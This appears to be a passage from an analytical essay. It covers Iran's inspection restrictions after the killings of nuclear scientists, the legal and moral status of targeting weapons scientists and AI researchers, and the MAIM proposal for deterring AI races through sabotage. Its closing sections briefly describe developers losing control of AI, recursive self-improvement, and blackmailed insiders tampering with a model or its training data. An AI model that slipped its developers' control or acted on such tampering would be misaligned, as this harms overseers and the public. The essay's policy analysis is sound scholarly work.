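Officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties, which suggests that deputies expected Rouhani's government to resist, as it did. Rouhani called the bill "detrimental to the process of diplomatic activities", according to the United States Institute of Peace's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*. RFE/RL's *Iran's Government Delays Implementation Of Law* reports that the government put off implementing the law and that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, complained that parliament had provided no money for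 it.

France, Germany and Britain urged Iran not to go ahead. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* reports that Rouhani reassured them on 9 December that Iran could quickly reverse every step if the United States returned to the JCPOA. Iran nevertheless began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021.

The deadline on inspections came next. In a letter of 15 February, reproduced in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran announced that it would stop eight groups of transparency measures on 23 February. They included the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places than basic safeguards do. Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano,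 replied that this rule was legally binding and that Iran could not suspend it alone.

Grossi then flew to Tehran, and Iran agreed to keep some of the extra monitoring for three months and to continue with basic safeguards, as Albright, Burkhard and Stricker explain in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). Inspectors could still visit declared sites and measure the uranium there. But they no longer had full access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so it became harder to rule out that Iran was setting machines aside for a secret plant.

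### Sabotage and the rise to 60%

Indirect talks between Iran and the Biden administration began in Vienna on 6 April 2021. Five days later an explosion cut the power to the centrifuges at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel, and on 13 April it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%. The next day Rouhani told Iran's enemies that the decision was "the answer to your malice", according to Press TV's *Rouhani* (2021).

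*Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?*, from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, interpreted the decision as a political message that Iran had gone as far as it could without making weapons-grade uranium. Iran started at about 9 grams an hour, or roughly a kilogram every five days. Salehi said almost at once that Iran would reduce this to 5 grams an hour, which suggested to SIPRI that Iran cared more about demonstrating the ability than about having the material. SIPRI added that Iran could easily reverse the step.

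This was a reasonable assessment in April 2021, but Iran never reversed the move. It began as a protest and by June 2025 had become the most dangerous part of the programme.

Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, called the sabotage a trap and said Iran would not let it affect the talks, which continued into 2022 before failing. But the negotiators now had more enrichment to reverse, and the inspectors had less information about what Iran had been doing.

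### How much was due to the killing?

In an explanatory note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran called the American withdrawal from the JCPOA and the renewed sanctions the root causes of the law. It mentioned Fakhrizadeh's murder and earlier sabotage at Natanz as part of the context. Iran had a reason to emphasise sanctions, since it wanted them lifted. But the law's text supports its account, because the conditions for keeping the inspections all concerned trade and money rather than the safety of scientists.

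Iran had also been breaking the JCPOA's limits since mid-2019. That July it raised enrichment from the permitted 3.67% to about 4.5%. According to USIP, Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, fell from at least a year in 2016 to two or three months by the time Biden took office in January 2021. Most of that fall must have happened before the new law took effect.

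Iran has also restricted inspectors without a killing prompting it. It had stopped applying the Additional Protocol once before, in 2006, after the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. It first suspended modified Code 3.1 in 2007, after new UN sanctions.

The bill existed before the assassination, so USIP goes too far in stating that parliament passed it "in response to the assassination". But deputies had left it unfinished for about three weeks, then passed it by a huge majority within five days of the killing, over the government's objections. Without the killing, Rouhani might have delayed the bill until Biden was in office, or had it weakened. The killing probably brought 20% enrichment and the cut in inspections forward by weeks or months, and it may have decided whether the bill became law at all. The move to 60% enrichment had a different immediate trigger, the sabotage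 at Natanz, and the American withdrawal was an underlying cause of all these steps.

The timing mattered because Biden wanted to revive the JCPOA. The law came into force on 25 December, and the deadline on inspections passed about five weeks after his inauguration. The deadline would have fallen around the inauguration if the Guardian Council had not extended it from one month to two.

George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?* (2020) that Fakhrizadeh's killing was meant less to stop a bomb than to set Tehran and the incoming US administration against each other. The result fits his theory, but the motive remains a guess. Mossad had watched Fakhrizadeh for years and may simply have acted when it got the chance.

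### After the war of June 2025

The effect on inspections was much greater in 2025, when Israel killed at least 14 scientists and both Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The war began two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States. On 25 June, the day after the ceasefire took hold, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into force a week later.

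The new law required inspectors to get permission from the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body. Unlike the 2020 law, it made the safety of nuclear facilities and scientists a condition for resuming normal cooperation. Tobey had warned of this argument in 2012, and Iran had now put it into law.

The killings were only part of the reason. Iran was also angry about the bombing of sites the IAEA had been inspecting, and about the agency board's 12 June resolution declaring Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

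In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Later that month UN sanctions returned at the initiative of Britain, France and Germany. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void in November, after the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's uranium.

A year later, inspectors still cannot visit the bombed sites. Grossi told the board in November 2026 that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, Murphy reports. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but the agency has been unable to verify Iran's stock since June 2025. The United States, Britain, France and Germany insist that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. The IAEA has suggested that Iran begin with "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges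 Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran objects to unlimited IAEA inspections because, it says, President Trump keeps threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

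Iran has also complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has demanded that the agency keep what it learns confidential. Associated Press learned of the complaint from a confidential IAEA report, which it saw no later than the day the agency sent it to member states. This gives Iran grounds to worry about confidentiality, though it does not show that the agency leaks scientists' names. The reward also makes interviews more difficult, because Iranian security officials will wonder whether a scientist who talks to foreigners is also selling information.

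Iran has real reason to fear an attack, since inspectors who found the uranium would report its location to a board on which the United States sits. The fear is also convenient for Iran, because nobody can check what it is doing in the meantime. Iran says it remains firmly committed to resuming safeguards once legal and practical conditions allow. Even if Iran means this, it would have trouble letting its surviving weapons scientists meet foreign inspectors.

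Any delay the attacks caused has also left the attackers with less information about Iran's nuclear work. Ephraim Asculai, who worked for both Israel's atomic energy commission and the IAEA, told the journalist Shimon Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that the military damage might delay Iran by no more than another two or three years. He thought a lasting solution would need effective inspections and a decision by Iran to give up its military ambitions.

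### The argument over leaving the NPT

Some Iranian politicians want to end Iran's obligation to admit inspectors altogether. A member can leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. If Iran left, its safeguards agreement would lapse, and the IAEA would lose its legal right under that agreement to inspect even Bushehr.

On 20 September 2026 the deputy Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, who had also defended the 2020 law against Rouhani's government, submitted a highest-urgency proposal to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argued that after two rounds of attacks membership brought Iran only harm. The Egyptian news site Vetogate also quoted an opponent, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, as saying that Iran would stay in the treaty on the instructions of higher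 officials (*مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*, 2026).

The deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said later that month that parliament would consider withdrawal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). In November another senior deputy called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). The idea therefore has vocal support in parliament, but deputies do not have the final say on nuclear policy. Iran's promise to resume safeguards also suggests that its leaders want to stay in for now. Supporters of withdrawal mostly cite the attacks as a whole, so the killing of scientists is at most part of their case.

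Ardestani defended membership in the treaty on narrow grounds. He warned that even debating withdrawal could bring Iran further harm, and said that the time to leave would be once it had a nuclear weapon, by which point it would already have broken the treaty.

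## Is a weapons scientist a lawful target, and would an AI researcher be one?

Whether a weapons scientist is a lawful target depends first on whether the attacker and the scientist's state are in an armed conflict. If they are not, human rights law and the UN Charter's ban on force protect even a scientist who is designing a bomb, unless killing him is the only way to stop an imminent attack. In an armed conflict, each side may kill the other's soldiers at almost any time, and civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Lawyers disagree about whether designing a nuclear weapon counts as taking a direct part.

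### Killing a scientist in peacetime

The killings of 2010 to 2020 are very hard to defend under peacetime law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, forbids states from taking life arbitrarily. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller explained in *Is Killing Iranian Nuclear Scientists Terrorism?* (Opinio Juris, 2012) that a targeted killing must be strictly necessary to prevent an imminent attack. Experts then thought Iran was at least two years from being able to produce a nuclear weapon, so a nuclear attack could not have been imminent.

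Days later, in Opinio Juris' *Israel* (2012), Heller wrote that the killings would have been illegal even if the victims had been helping to build a weapon, though he did not find the opposite view completely unreasonable. But Israel had apparently concluded by then that Iran was not trying to build one, which he thought made the killings indefensible.

Heller also classed the bombings as terrorism under a UN convention that Israel and the United States have joined. It covers anyone who unlawfully sets off an explosive in a public place in order to kill. The convention exempts armed forces, but Mossad is a civilian agency. One reader replied that the convention's definition of military forces might include Mossad. Unlike human rights law, which does not distinguish between weapons, the convention does not cover ordinary shootings. It would therefore apply to the bomb that killed Majid Shahriari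 but not to the gunmen who killed Darioush Rezaeinejad.

After Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's death in 2020, Agnes Callamard, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that targeted killings abroad and outside armed conflict violate both human rights law and the UN Charter, according to Israel National News. Henning Büttner reached much the same conclusion in Völkerrechtsblog's *One man's martyr is another man's malignant nuclear missile designer*. However, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people under a state's jurisdiction, and Fakhrizadeh died in Iran, outside the territory of whoever killed him. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes interpreted jurisdiction narrowly. Under that interpretation, the covenant would forbid a state to shoot a prisoner but not to shoot the same man from a distance abroad. Büttner prefers a broader interpretation,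 which includes people whose lives a state's actions foreseeably affect, and he quotes a British court's remark that killing by force is "the ultimate exercise of physical control over another human being".

The UN Charter forbids using force against another state, wherever the victim is. Some lawyers think that killing one person is too minor to count as force. Büttner disagrees in Fakhrizadeh's case, because the attackers apparently meant to change Iran's policy by killing him. But he also argues that a single killing is not grave enough to be an "armed attack", so Iran would have had no right to respond with force.

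The UN Charter allows self-defence, and the dispute is about how early a state may act. The traditional test requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Nicholas Tsagourias, a professor of international law, argues in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025) that this test makes little sense for nuclear weapons, because a country hit by a nuclear strike may not survive to defend itself. He would let a state act in its "last window of opportunity", considering how severe and how likely the attack would be. Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted similar views.

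Tsagourias was defending Israel's attack of June 2025. His test would be much harder to meet for the earlier killings, since nothing suggests that January 2010 or July 2011 was Israel's last chance to stop a bomb, and diplomacy limited the programme several years later.

Hays Parks, who headed the US Army's International Law Branch, was unusually willing to treat scientists as wartime targets, but he accepted that they have protection in peacetime. His legal memorandum for the Army, *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989), states that in peacetime a country's citizens are entitled to immunity from deliberate violence by another country's agents. Parks made an exception for self-defence, which he thought could include defence against a "continuing threat". A government could try to stretch that phrase to cover a nuclear programme, but his examples were bandits, guerrillas and terrorists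 who had already used violence.

### Were Israel and Iran already at war?

Israel's defenders can avoid most of these objections if Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict. Liron Libman, a former head of the Israeli army's international law department, raised this possibility in October 2012, just after groups in Gaza that he called Iran's proxies had fired rockets at the city of Beer Sheva and Hezbollah had sent a drone into Israel. He pointed out that the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein had defended the 1981 bombing of Iraq's reactor as part of a war that began in 1948 and never formally ended. Joyner (2012), in *Colonel Liron Libman, Former Head of the Israeli IDF International Law Department*, replied that Israel and Iran were not in an armed conflict and that claiming otherwise was "grasping at straws". Libman answered that he had only wanted lawyers to consider the possibility.

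Joyner had the better argument in 2012. Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, explains in *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025) that a war between Israel and an armed group becomes a war with Iran only if Iran has "overall control" of the group. Supplying weapons and money is not enough. Even in 2025, he found no conclusive public evidence of such control.

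The case for applying the law of war became stronger in 2024, when Iran and Israel attacked each other directly in April and again in October. Völkerrechtsblog's *Evaluating Israel's Strikes in Iran* (2025) dates the conflict from that April at the latest, or arguably from Iran's revolution in 1979. The 1979 date would bring all five killings of 2010 to 2020 under the law of war. But that law gives both sides the same rights and duties, so it would also cover any Iranian attack on Israel's weapons scientists. Israel is unlikely to accept that its scientists have been potential targets since 1979.

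Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* argues that the June 2025 fighting was part of a conflict that had continued since October 2023, through Iran's support for its allies, the missile exchanges of 2024 and Iranian threats of further attacks. The article responds to Marko Milanovic, who objected that the occasional Hezbollah or Houthi missile could not make it necessary and proportionate to bomb nuclear plants and kill Iran's military leaders. Zwanenburg also doubts that the conflict was continuous, because Israel and Iran had not fought each other directly for more than six months before that June.

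This dispute matters for whether Israel was entitled to attack at all. It matters much less for whether the scientists were lawful targets, because Zwanenburg and Tsagourias both think that the law of war applies to an opening strike as well as to the fighting that follows. That law also applies regardless of who started the war, so a scientist could be a lawful target even if the war itself was unlawful. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a guide to the 2026 war, says that the United States and Israel broke the UN Charter by attacking, but judges their choice of targets by the same rules as Iran's.

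### Applying the Red Cross's tests to a bomb designer

Armies may attack any enemy soldier, including a physicist, unless the soldier has surrendered or been captured or wounded. Richard Kemp, a former British army officer, defended the killing of Fakhrizadeh partly by arguing that he was a brigadier general in the Revolutionary Guards, according to Tikvah's *The Moral and Legal Case for Killing an Iranian Nuclear Scientist* (2020). If Kemp is right about the rank, Fakhrizadeh would have been a lawful target in wartime, but in peacetime a general has the same right to life as anybody else.

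The status of the scientists killed in 2025 is less clear. The eleven on the Israeli army's list had all worked at or with SPND, but defence research organisations also employ civilians. According to *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, civilian employees remain civilians unless the state has incorporated them into its forces, formally or by giving them a continuing combat role.

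A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC held meetings with experts over five years to discuss what this means. The experts could not agree on several points, so the resulting guidance is the ICRC's own interpretation and does not bind states. Under the guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three of its tests.

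An act meets the threshold of harm if it is likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people. The harm need not have happened yet. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point who took part in the meetings, argues in Articles of War's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that a bomb designer's work easily meets this threshold, because an enemy's nuclear weapon restricts what opposing generals dare to do even if it is never used. His argument is convincing if the state is building a bomb, but less so if the designer is only keeping open the option to build one, because the harm then depends on a decision that the government may never take.

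Direct causation is the hardest test for a bomb designer to meet. The ICRC's guidance requires the act to cause the harm in a single step, or to be an integral part of a particular military operation that does so. Aiming a missile meets this test, but designing one does not, because other people have to build the weapon, a government has to decide to use it, and soldiers have to launch it. The guidance lists scientific research and weapon design as examples of indirect participation. This is true even if nobody could have built the weapon without the designer, just as the people who supply an army's food remain civilians even though it cannot fight without them.

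Belligerent nexus requires that the act be designed to help one side in the conflict by harming the other. This depends on the purpose of the work, and the scientist's private feelings are mostly irrelevant. A designer whose government forces him to work on a bomb can still meet the requirement, but a scientist who has no idea that his work is for a weapon does not. Schmitt adds that research does not meet the requirement merely because it is useful to a weapons programme.

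On the ICRC's interpretation, then, the designer remains protected, because he fails on causation.

A civilian can be attacked only while he is taking a direct part in hostilities, though lawyers disagree about how long that period lasts if he does so repeatedly. Work on the Amad Plan in 2003 could not by itself make a man a target in 2025, so Israel would need evidence that he had recently been working on a weapon.

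### The argument for an exception

A footnote in the guidance has become important to the defence of the 2025 killings. It says the experts generally regarded civilian weapons scientists as protected, but some doubted whether this could hold in extreme cases, where one person's expertise might decide a war. The footnote's example is nuclear weapons experts during the Second World War.

Schmitt remembers the idea finding "a fair degree of traction". But Zwanenburg quotes the record of the 2006 meeting, in which several experts insisted that nuclear weapons experts had been protected since the war "regardless of their value to the war effort". Another expert agreed with the general rule but wondered about an exception. The footnote is therefore evidence that some participants considered the question open, but only weak evidence that the law contains an exception.

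Parks had gone much further in 1989. In a memorandum for the U.S. Army, he proposed as a rule of thumb that if a state exempts a man from military service because his civilian job is worth more to the war, the enemy may be entitled to attack him. His main example was a scientist in a key position in a vital weapons programme. More than 90% of the people on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, were civilians, and Parks thought their work had made them legitimate targets. He also wrote that when the Allies bombed the German rocket centre at Peenemünde, they thought it as important to kill the scientists as to destroy the missiles.

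The memorandum states that it is not a statement of policy, and Parks admitted that experts disagreed on how much participation makes a civilian a target. His rule of thumb also covers too many people. Britain exempted miners and farm workers from conscription in the Second World War because it needed coal and food, but hardly anyone would say this entitled Germany to hunt them down. Parks's example covered only key weapons scientists, but his rule provides no reason to limit the exception to them.

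Schmitt offers a better test, which he first proposed in 2004. He asks whether the person performs an indispensable function in making it possible to use force against the enemy. For a nuclear scientist, the answer depends on how advanced the programme is, what he does in it, how much it relies on him and whether the weapon could be delivered. The test reflects the fact that a first nuclear bomb might change a war completely, while one more shell rarely changes it.

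Its weakness is that an attacker has to answer these questions from secret and often poor intelligence. In doubtful cases, Schmitt argues for treating the person as a participant, partly because this encourages civilians to stay away from hostilities. The ICRC instead presumes that the person is protected. Under Schmitt's presumption, the Americans' mistaken fear of Werner Heisenberg could have led to his death.

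Lawyers disagree about whether the June 2025 killings were lawful. Schmitt leans towards thinking they were, based on the public evidence, but says he does not have enough facts. Tsagourias thinks they may have been lawful because the scientists' expertise could not easily be replaced. Zwanenburg thinks they were probably illegal, and doubts that any one scientist today matters as much as Robert Oppenheimer did in the 1940s. Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025), consider the deliberate killing of these scientists a war crime and describe the American position as a minority view.

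The evidence on replacement favours the critics. Tsagourias's argument is strongest for a few specialists, such as the men who could calculate a bomb's yield, and much weaker for the other victims, some of whom had no known link to weapons work. By 2026 Israel was reportedly also targeting possible replacements, and it is hard to call a scientist irreplaceable if he matters because he could replace someone else.

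### Bombing a scientist at home

If a scientist is a protected civilian, a deliberate attack on him is illegal even if nobody else is hurt. If he is a lawful target, his wife, children and neighbours are still civilians, and his home does not become a military target just because he sleeps there. The attacker must take feasible precautions to spare these civilians and must not attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage.

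A weapons laboratory can itself be a lawful target, so an attack on it can be lawful even if it kills civilian scientists inside. Their deaths count as incidental harm, which the attacker must weigh against the military advantage of destroying the building. Justifying the bombing of the same scientists at home requires a separate argument that they are directly participating in hostilities.

Israel killed many of the scientists in their homes in 2025. Unless it has secret evidence that Mostafa Sadati-Armaki worked on weapons, the attack on him would have been illegal even if it had not also killed his relatives.

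Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber's case is less clear, because he worked at SPND. The legal test uses the advantage the attacker reasonably expected, so the modest delay that American agencies later reported does not decide whether the attack was lawful. But Israel killed him hours before a ceasefire, and a designer whose work might produce a weapon months later could hardly have affected the remaining fighting. The advantage must have been mostly in preventing a future bomb. It is doubtful that such a distant benefit is "concrete and direct" enough to outweigh at least eight other deaths.

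Israel has published little evidence that would let outsiders judge the killings. Joyner writes that in 2012 Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, told him that judges can review military necessity objectively and that governments have the burden of proving it. By that standard, a government that kills a man it calls a key weapons scientist still has to show why this was necessary.

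### Can killing a weapons scientist be morally right?

The moral argument for these killings is based on self-defence. One reader of Heller's article at Opinio Juris compared the scientists to a neighbour who is building a weapon to kill you, and argued that you may kill him or his supplier if you have to. Applied to a weapons scientist, the argument needs four premises:

1. The programme threatens innocent people with an unjust attack.
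2. The scientist is responsible enough for this threat to lose his right not to be attacked.
3. Killing him would substantially reduce the threat.
4. Nothing less harmful would work as well.

The neighbour in the example has already decided to kill you, whereas Iran denied wanting a bomb, and even a government that builds one may want it only to deter attack. Israel's defenders can reply that a small chance of national destruction justifies drastic action. This is a serious argument, but other countries could use it too. Iran could fear destruction by Israel's nuclear weapons, yet few people who accept the argument for Israel would let Iran kill Israeli physicists.

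Even if the threat is real, the scientist does not decide whether to use the bomb, and perhaps not whether to build it. That reduces his responsibility, but if he knowingly designs a weapon for an unjust attack, he shares the blame with his leaders. Killing people whose contribution is more remote is much harder to justify. Another reader objected that the neighbour argument would also permit killing professors who teach nuclear science and the young people they teach. A defender of the argument has to limit it to people who knowingly work on a weapon, and several of the Iranian victims were both teachers and, allegedly, weapons scientists.

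Coercion matters more morally than legally. A man who designs a detonator because he fears for his family is less to blame than one who volunteers. It might still be permissible to stop him by force if millions of lives depended on it, just as people may defend themselves against an attacker who is acting under threat. But killing him would require a much stronger reason than killing a volunteer, because he bears little guilt. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani was openly willing to work on nuclear weapons, but nobody outside Iran knows how free most of the others were.

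The weakest premise in the Iranian case is that killing the scientist would reduce the threat. Self-defence permits killing to prevent harm, not to punish someone for what he has done. Killing a scientist prevents little if a colleague can take over his work within months, and nobody has shown that the killings of 2010 to 2020 delayed a bomb.

Supporters often argue that the alternatives are worse. A Commentary opinion piece quoted in Small Wars Journal calls the killings the least destructive option, compared with accepting a nuclear Iran or starting a major war. A few deaths might well be preferable if those were the only choices, but the 2015 nuclear agreement removed most of Iran's enriched uranium without killing anyone, and the CIA persuaded some scientists to defect. The argument also fails for 2025 and 2026, when Israel killed scientists as part of a major war.

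Hecker and Milani reject threats against scientists as morally indefensible, whoever makes them. They argue that such threats damage the free exchange of ideas and endanger experts whose help the world needs to reduce nuclear risks. These are good reasons against a policy of killing scientists, but they do not justify an absolute ban. If Heisenberg had been weeks from giving Hitler an atomic bomb, the harm to scientific exchange would have been a poor reason to spare him.

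The physicist Qaiumzadeh (2025), in *Academic assassinations are a threat to global science*, objects more narrowly to killing scientists for their expertise, and warns that young researchers may abandon important fields out of fear. A defender could answer that Israel attacks scientists for their work, not their knowledge. But this does not fit the strategic case for the killings, which Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, described as destroying knowledge. A scientist who quits the programme keeps his knowledge, so if the aim is to destroy it, he would still be a target because of what he could do.

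### Three AI researchers

Qaiumzadeh asks what would stop rival states from targeting AI researchers if killing scientists became normal. In peacetime, the law gives AI researchers the same protection as nuclear scientists. Competition over AI is not an armed conflict, however intense it becomes. Even Tsagourias's broad version of self-defence requires a threatened armed attack, and getting ahead in a technology is not one, so a government could not rely on it by claiming that it had one last chance to act before a rival's lead became impossible to reverse.

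In wartime, anyone outside the armed forces and organised armed groups is a civilian, so the status of AI experts is clearer than Frazier (2025) suggests in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* He calls it unclear whether they are civilians, and notes that nuclear weapons scientists usually work for the state, while AI experts mostly work for private companies with both commercial and military customers. It is harder to determine which kinds of work would make them lose their protection from attack.

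A civilian engineer at a military laboratory might build software that identifies targets. While she is developing it for general use, the ICRC would treat her like any other weapon designer and regard her participation as indirect. Schmitt's test might make her a lawful target if the army's attacks depended on her. If, during a war, she adjusted the software overnight to recognise the air defences that pilots would attack in the morning, she would probably lose her protection from attack even under the ICRC's stricter rule. The ICRC counts identifying targets and analysing intelligence for a particular attack as direct participation.

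A bomb designer's work is usually finished long before anyone uses the weapon, but an AI engineer can change a system while soldiers are using it. The ICRC's single-step test, which protects nuclear scientists well, may therefore give some military AI engineers little protection.

A researcher at a private company might train a general-purpose model that an army adopts a year later. Her work may be very valuable to the army, but she did not design it to harm an enemy in a conflict, so it fails the test of belligerent nexus. Schmitt agrees that useful research is not enough. Her position would change if she began adapting the model for particular military operations. Even before then, the data centre where she works may be a lawful target if it runs military software, and an attack on it could lawfully kill her as incidental harm if civilian deaths were not excessive.

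The author of an openly published method has the strongest protection. Any army can use his paper, including the attacker's, so publishing it does not support one side against another. Several other people also have to turn the method into a working system before it can hurt anyone. He would remain protected even if every targeting system in the war relied on his idea. He could lose that protection only through other work, such as secretly helping an army apply the method in an attack.

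One person could do all three kinds of work in the same month, and an enemy would struggle to tell which she was doing on a given day. Her legal protection would then depend on the rule for doubtful cases. Schmitt argued for resolving doubt against civilians because this encourages them to keep their distance from the fighting. That reasoning makes some sense for an engineer who can refuse a military contract, but none for a researcher whose employer sells her model to an army after she has finished it, or for an author who cannot control who reads his paper.

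## Would a strategy of sabotaging rival AI projects lead states to coerce researchers?

Peacetime law protects AI researchers, but a government that expects a rival to gain lasting power over it may ignore the law. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted that AI would put governments in this position. They expected states to sabotage rival AI projects rather than wait for one to succeed, and proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

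The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state would hold back from racing to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) because it would expect other states to sabotage the attempt.

### How mutual sabotage is supposed to work

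Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use this power peacefully.

Hendrycks and Khoja think such a lead would most likely come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. Rivals could then find it impossible to close a gap of a few months. The developers might also lose control of the AI, which would threaten their allies as well as their enemies. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore regard sabotaging such a project as self-defence.

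A state would begin by spying on its rival. It could then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, points out that escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down.

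Supporters of MAIM also propose measures to keep the threat of sabotage from causing a war. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they would not tolerate. They would avoid fortifying data centres, and would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. Inspections and technical checks on chips could eventually supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that this threat will persuade states to accept these checks. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it cannot see, and it would only get the inspections after the threat had worked.

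Other critics doubt that deterrence can work for AI as it did for nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed the conditions that made nuclear deterrence reliable and found most of them missing or uncertain for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since a state would attack a rival's project before it succeeded.

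| Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A missile launch clearly crosses a red line | Progress is gradual, so no single step clearly crosses one | Fully automated AI research can be the red line, and vaguer lines also deter |
| The victim can see the missiles coming | A state may hide its project, and outsiders may misjudge its power | States can spy on AI companies now and could agree on inspections later |
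| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody knows who will carry it out |
| Retaliation is almost certain to succeed | Sabotage may fail, and the rival can rebuild | The rival still has to spend time and money protecting its project |

### Are researchers among the targets?

The strategy's steps from espionage to open hostilities do not include killing or abducting researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss such attacks in their reply either. They describe data centres, chip supplies and the poor security of AI companies as the weak points.

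But the original proposal does involve people in milder ways. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that blackmailed insiders could carry out covert sabotage, for example by tampering with a model or its training data. Blackmail is a form of coercion, and an insider with that kind of access may well be a researcher. Arnold (2025) points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the proposal also includes the professional activities of a rival's scientists among the things states should watch. Knowing what each scientist contributes would help an intelligence service choose whom to threaten.

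*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, lists six things China might do to stop an American project, from least to most severe. "Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers" is third, after cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage of data centres. The last three are conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes and a high-altitude nuclear explosion that would destroy electronics across the United States. Delaney is predicting these actions rather than recommending them, and thinks the more severe ones are much less likely.

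Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. They published the comparison three months after the war of June 2025, in which the United States bombed enrichment plants and Israel killed scientists. The bombing resembles the strikes on data centres that they discuss, but states that followed this example would also have a precedent for attacking people.

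### The argument that sabotage would spread to people

The worry about researchers depends on five premises:

1. A state finds a rival's AI project intolerable.
2. It cannot reliably find the project's compute (its chips and data centres) or put it out of action.
3. The project depends on a few people, and they are easy to reach.
4. Losing those people would delay the project.
5. The rival cannot deter an attack on them.

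If all five are true, the state has a strong reason to threaten, abduct or kill the researchers. But it might attack researchers even if it could also destroy the compute, just as Israel attacked both scientists and nuclear sites in 2025. A state needs less justification for blackmail and travel bans than for killing, because they take fewer resources and are less likely to start a war.

### Would a state find a rival's project intolerable?

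Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives him about a 25% chance that this kind of deterrence will work.

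Researchers would be in danger before anyone backed down, so the first two figures matter more here. Together they imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage by any method. Delaney gives no separate figure for assassination. His numbers are personal judgements, and his readers disagreed with them in both directions. One put the chance that China would be afraid at about 90%. Another doubted that the party's older leaders would take superintelligence that seriously, since Chinese companies could always assure them the gap was small.

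Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons why a government might tolerate a rival's progress. At the time, they thought China was only about six months behind the United States. China might also be able to steal the leading model, and its nuclear weapons might still protect it from a more advanced rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a six-month gap would widen if the leader's AI began to improve itself recursively.

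AI development has sped up. Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, according to an independent analysis reported by AP (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Such figures could reassure a foreign government or lead it to conclude that it was time to attack.

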